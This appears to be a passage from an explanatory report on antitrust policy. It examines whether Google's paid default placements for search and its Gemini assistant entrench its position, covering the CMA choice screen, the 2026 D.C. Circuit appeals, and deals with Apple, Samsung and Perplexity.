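The CMA argues that switching can be a misleading measure of success, because an informed user may still prefer Google. It plans to look at whether people know about the alternatives and engage with the choice, which is a reasonable way to judge whether the choice screen helps users. But the CMA also expects the rule to strengthen competition by giving rivals more users, and therefore more data to improve their products. Rivals will not gain those users or that data if nearly everyone knowingly stays with Google.

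In Russia, by contrast, the domestic search engine Yandex gained share after a choice screen appeared on Android phones in 2017. Yandex was already a strong competitor, whereas the CMA found that British consumers knew little about search engines other than Google.

ChatGPT already has many UK users, so it might do better on a choice screen than a little-known search engine. The existing UK results cannot show this, because those screens offered no AI assistants. Many people who like ChatGPT for longer questions may still prefer Google when they type a website's name into the address bar.

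## The 2026 appeals and the evidence on whether paid defaults entrench an AI assistant

Both sides have appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Google wants the court to overturn the 2024 finding that its search deals were illegal. The Justice Department and the states want Judge Mehta to reconsider his refusal to ban Google's payments for defaults. They say AI makes the question urgent, and Gemini has grown quickly since the remedies hearing. In August 2026 Google announced that Gemini had a billion monthly users, five days after OpenAI announced the same figure for ChatGPT. It is much harder to tell how many of Gemini's users came through paid placement.

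### What the appeals could change

The plaintiffs filed their notices of appeal on 3 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google (2026) filed its opening brief on 22 May, and the plaintiffs responded in July. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court for priority, hoping for oral argument as early as 9 December. The court had not scheduled an argument by 21 October, the date of the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

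Google asks the D.C. Circuit to reverse the whole judgment, which would remove the limits on its Gemini contracts. If the finding of illegality stands, Google accepts a ban on repeating the conduct that Mehta found unlawful and challenges only the orders to share search data and results with competitors, especially AI companies. The limits on Gemini contracts therefore depend mostly on whether the 2024 ruling survives.

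A win for the plaintiffs would not ban payments immediately, because the department is asking the D.C. Circuit to send the question back to Mehta with instructions on how to decide it. The department describes the ban as covering "search-related payments", so Mehta might also have to decide whether it covers Gemini. The advocacy group Economic Liberties asks the court to ban payments for both search and generative AI products in *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*.

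### The argument for a payment ban

The Justice Department argues that Mehta considered the questions about remedies in the wrong order. It reads *United States v. du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision, to mean that a judge in a government antitrust case must first work out which remedies would restore competition, and may weigh the harm to others only when choosing among those remedies. The trial judge in that case had refused to make the chemical company du Pont give up shares it had acquired illegally, because this would hurt innocent stockholders. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and required du Pont to give up the shares.

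Mehta refused the ban mainly to protect Google's partners, although he wrote that it could bring "a much-needed thaw". According to the department, he never decided whether his other remedies would be enough. The department argues that partners' losses are no reason to withhold an effective remedy, even if Google's money helps them build better products. It also argues that a court may not sacrifice competition in search to help competition in phones and browsers.

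Mehta had also cited Allcott and colleagues' finding that many users would be worse off with Bing. The department replies that the study did not estimate the long-term benefits of restoring competition. It adds that if short-term losses could defeat a remedy, the most entrenched monopolists would get the mildest treatment, because their products would be better, partly as a result of shutting rivals out, and their partners would depend on their money.

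One of the harms Mehta identified in 2024 does not depend on exclusivity. Google's revenue share gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine, and Apple will have that reason as long as Google pays. The Justice Department says the judgment does nothing about this.

The states make a similar case in their own brief. In July they asked the D.C. Circuit to make Mehta design a remedy that gives competitors efficient ways to reach users, according to MLex's *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough* (2026). In October they warned that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, also supports a ban and announced its brief in *AAI Urges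 DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026).

Mehta has said he could revisit a ban later, but the department thinks that would be too late for AI. It says data-sharing will take years to affect competition, whereas a ban would lead partners to seek other offers immediately. By the time Mehta acted, Google might have used its search profits to fend off the AI products that now threaten it. It is also unclear what would justify revisiting a ban. Google says circumstances must have changed, the plaintiffs disagree, and Mehta has not decided.

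Mehta's own doubts about whether his remedies would work help the department's legal argument. But *du Pont* is not evidence that a payment ban would work either, and Mehta had found the plaintiffs' main estimate of a ban's effects too speculative. If the case returned to him, he could still decide that his existing remedies were sufficient, or he could choose a partial ban. The department accepts that if a partial and a complete ban would both be effective, he could consider which did less harm to third parties.

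### Google's claim that it won on merit

Google says it won its defaults by offering the best product at the best price. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in a later filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It also denies that its browser deals were exclusive. Apple sold bookmarks in Safari to Bing and Yahoo, and Google says Apple and Mozilla themselves chose to build browsers with a single default search engine.

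Google points to cases in which a rival offered a larger share of revenue or held the default position and still lost. Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from a Bing default, but Apple expected to earn less than it did with Google because users would abandon Bing. In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox. Users left Yahoo, which added more advertisements to make up the lost revenue, and Mozilla went back to Google. Google still has 80% of searches on Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's preinstalled Edge browser.

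The department asks why Google would have paid $26 billion a year for defaults if rivals had no chance of winning them. Google first paid Apple for exclusivity in 2005, after becoming concerned that Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked for the option of using another default while keeping its revenue share, and Google refused. The department also draws a different lesson from Windows, where the searches Bing gained through Edge helped Microsoft improve Bing until its quality on desktop computers nearly matched Google's.

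Google also objects that Mehta never estimated how much of its market share came from the contracts. It argues that a judge who is 80% confident that the contracts captured 5% of the market should order a different remedy from one who is 80% confident that they captured 45%. The department answers that nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed without more than a decade of such contracts, and that the law does not require anyone to. Google has a point that the remedy should be proportionate to the contracts' effect, but that effect is hard to estimate in large part because Google kept them in place for so long.

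If Google is right that people abandon a default when they strongly prefer something else, its payments for Gemini may be less dangerous than critics fear. People sought out Google for search, but for assistants they have often sought out ChatGPT, which a Samsung owner can install just as a Windows user installs Chrome. But the department's question applies here too. Google presumably expects something in return for paying Samsung, and its staff thought preloading would bring Gemini more users.

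### The deals for assistants

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Apple's assistant, Siri, as part of a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. Apple pays Google under this arrangement. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. The assistant is still called Siri, and the companies said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud system.

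In a September essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Ramzanali and Thayer say the Siri deal uses the same tactic as the search deals, which is to buy distribution before rivals can. Both are technology policy specialists who filed a brief in the appeal. But Google pays Apple for the Safari default and gains the people who search there as users, whereas in the Siri deal Apple buys a component from Google and keeps the relationship with the user. The Siri deal gives Google revenue and denies another supplier a valuable place in Siri, but it does not put the Gemini app in front of iPhone owners.

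Economic Liberties suspects that Google is indirectly subsidising the arrangement, because the estimated $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple for search is far more than Apple pays for Gemini. The judgment's Apple clause would forbid making one payment depend on the other, but the two sums alone do not show that this is happening.

The judgment, which Mehta entered about five weeks before the Siri deal was announced, is less clear on whether its one-year limit on distribution contracts applies to that multi-year deal. An ordinary purchase of a model by Apple seems to fall outside the limit, since Google is not paying for distribution. The limit could apply if Google gave Apple a discount for using Gemini throughout Siri, or if a court treated the model inside Siri as a GenAI Product in its own right.

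Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would be able to pass some requests to ChatGPT, with the user's permission. Bloomberg reported at the time that neither company was paying the other in cash. Instead, Apple got a chatbot without having to build one, and OpenAI got access to iPhone owners.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI over that deal in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system, which gave OpenAI users and prompts that rivals could not get. They also alleged that Apple had held Grok back in its app store rankings. Apple replied that the agreement was not exclusive and that it intended to work with other AI companies. That autumn the judge let the case go forward without ruling on the merits.

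Apple's deal to use Google's model in Siri supports its claim that it was free to work with others. The deal does not fully answer xAI's complaint, because supplying the model behind Siri is different from being a chatbot that users can call from Siri. The lawsuit also addresses conduct that the Google judgment cannot, because Mehta's rules bind only Google. Anyone who objects to an exclusive deal between two other companies has to prove a separate case.

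Perplexity has had mixed results with phone makers. Its 2025 agreement with Motorola put its app on new phones, but did not make it the default assistant or give it a wake word. In February 2026 Samsung announced that it would build Perplexity into its next flagship phones, where users could call it by saying "Hey Plex". The companies did not say in either announcement who was paying. Google's agreement with Samsung was not exclusive, which allowed Samsung to add a rival with its own wake word. But Perplexity still had to share the phone with an assistant that Google was paying Samsung to promote.

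### Why paid defaults might entrench Gemini

Ramzanali and Thayer argue that Google's search monopoly gave it the cash, computing power and data to build Gemini, as well as an audience for it. Google could promote generative AI by adding AI Overviews to its search pages. By May 2026 these appeared on more than 43% of Google searches, and users could turn them into a chat. Google has also added Gemini to Gmail, Maps, Drive and Photos, and it controls Android. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, have nothing comparable.

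Much of this advantage comes from Google's control of its own products rather than from paid defaults. Google can put AI in its own search results without anyone's permission, so a payment ban would not remove AI Overviews. Paid defaults extend its reach to places it does not control, such as the side button on a Samsung phone. Those places may become more valuable as assistants do more. An assistant needs operating system permissions to read the screen or operate other apps, and a preinstalled default can have them from the start.

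Google may also gain more from a default than a rival whose assistant is equally profitable. Suppose each assistant earns $10 a year per user. Suppose also that someone who uses ChatGPT instead of Gemini makes fewer Google searches, which costs Google $8 a year in advertising revenue. A default that moves one user from one assistant to the other is then worth $10 a year to OpenAI but $18 to Google. As in the earlier bidding example, Google can win without exclusivity, here even if its assistant earns no more per user. These figures are invented, and Google's advantage would shrink if Gemini replaced as many Google searches as ChatGPT did.

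A default could be worth even more if it makes the assistant better. Santesteban, also writing in ProMarket, argues that defaults may matter more in AI search than in traditional search, because the company that holds the default receives data and learning signals from users' sessions. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much a company with a billion users can learn from another million conversations. For search, Allcott and colleagues found that access to Google's data would improve Bing only slightly. The argument also depends on who receives the data, which is why the private cloud arrangement for Siri matters.

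Assistants may also be harder to leave than search engines, for which Allcott and colleagues found negligible switching costs. Someone whose assistant remembers their projects, preferences and past conversations has a reason to stay, because a new one would start without that information.

People's history with an assistant favors whichever one they used first. For many, that was ChatGPT, which gives them a reason to ignore the Gemini button on a new phone. A paid default is likely to matter most for people who have not yet settled on an assistant. If they start with Gemini because it came with the phone, banning the payments several years later may not lead them to consider other assistants.

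### Why they might not

ChatGPT is the best evidence that an assistant can succeed without Google's help. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 with no default on any phone, and it grew mainly by word of mouth. No recent newcomer to search had done this. Mehta relied on the strength of such rivals when he declined to ban payments, and Google cites their success in its appeal.

People can also use several assistants. Installing another app takes a minute, and someone might use ChatGPT for writing, Claude for programming and Gemini for a quick question from the lock screen. So a rival that loses a default loses some use but not necessarily the customer. This is less reassuring if people gradually give more tasks to the assistant that has their history and can operate their phone.

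The payments can also keep phones cheaper or support a small browser such as Firefox. Partners do not yet rely on Gemini payments as they do on search payments, but they may come to. The department would reply that buyers should get such benefits from competition between assistants, including competition to pay for placement, rather than from the profits of an unlawful search monopoly.

Google's financial ties to its rivals make its incentives harder to judge. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing power, and OpenAI also uses its cloud. Ramzanali and Thayer think this weakens competition because Google profits whichever company wins. These ties could also reduce how much Google is willing to pay to prevent Anthropic's assistant from becoming a default, though Google would still earn more from a user of its own assistant.

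### What the user figures can show

In its appeal, Google cites OpenAI's 85% market share, but that figure dates from December 2024, when Gemini had 7%. By August 2026, each company's assistant had about a billion monthly users. Market share and monthly users are different measures, but Google has clearly closed much of the gap. It can no longer describe itself as a minor challenger in assistants, which was an important part of the case for letting it pay for defaults.

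The figures do not show that defaults caused the change. Google's agreement with Samsung took effect in January 2025, but Google also released Gemini 3 that November, and the model was good enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Google was also promoting Gemini throughout its own products. Any of these could have produced much of the growth, and they probably reinforced one another, since people are more likely to keep a default that works well.

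Someone who pressed the side button once by accident also counts as one monthly user, the same as someone who uses the assistant all day. If a billion people each send ChatGPT 40 prompts a month and a billion each send Gemini 10, ChatGPT handles 80% of the prompts. Many people will be in both groups, so the number of distinct people could be anywhere from one to two billion. Since Siri carries Apple's name, Google's count of Gemini users may be a poor measure of how much people use Gemini's models through an iPhone.

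Sales of AI models to software developers offer a partial comparison, because phone defaults don't determine which model a developer chooses. Google had 21% of that revenue in December 2025, according to one estimate cited by Ramzanali and Thayer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88%. Google was therefore a strong but not dominant competitor in this market. However, developers and consumers want different things from a model, so the difference between this share and Gemini's position among consumers does not measure the effect of defaults.

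A better test would compare similar people whose phones came with different assistants. The US judgment may make this easier, because Google has to pay for each phone separately and a maker can put Gemini on the side button of some models but not others. Buyers of cheap phones and flagships differ in many ways, so the best evidence would come from assigning the default at random, as Allcott and colleagues did for search. Researchers would then need to follow people long enough to see whether those who started with Gemini still used it after trying another assistant.
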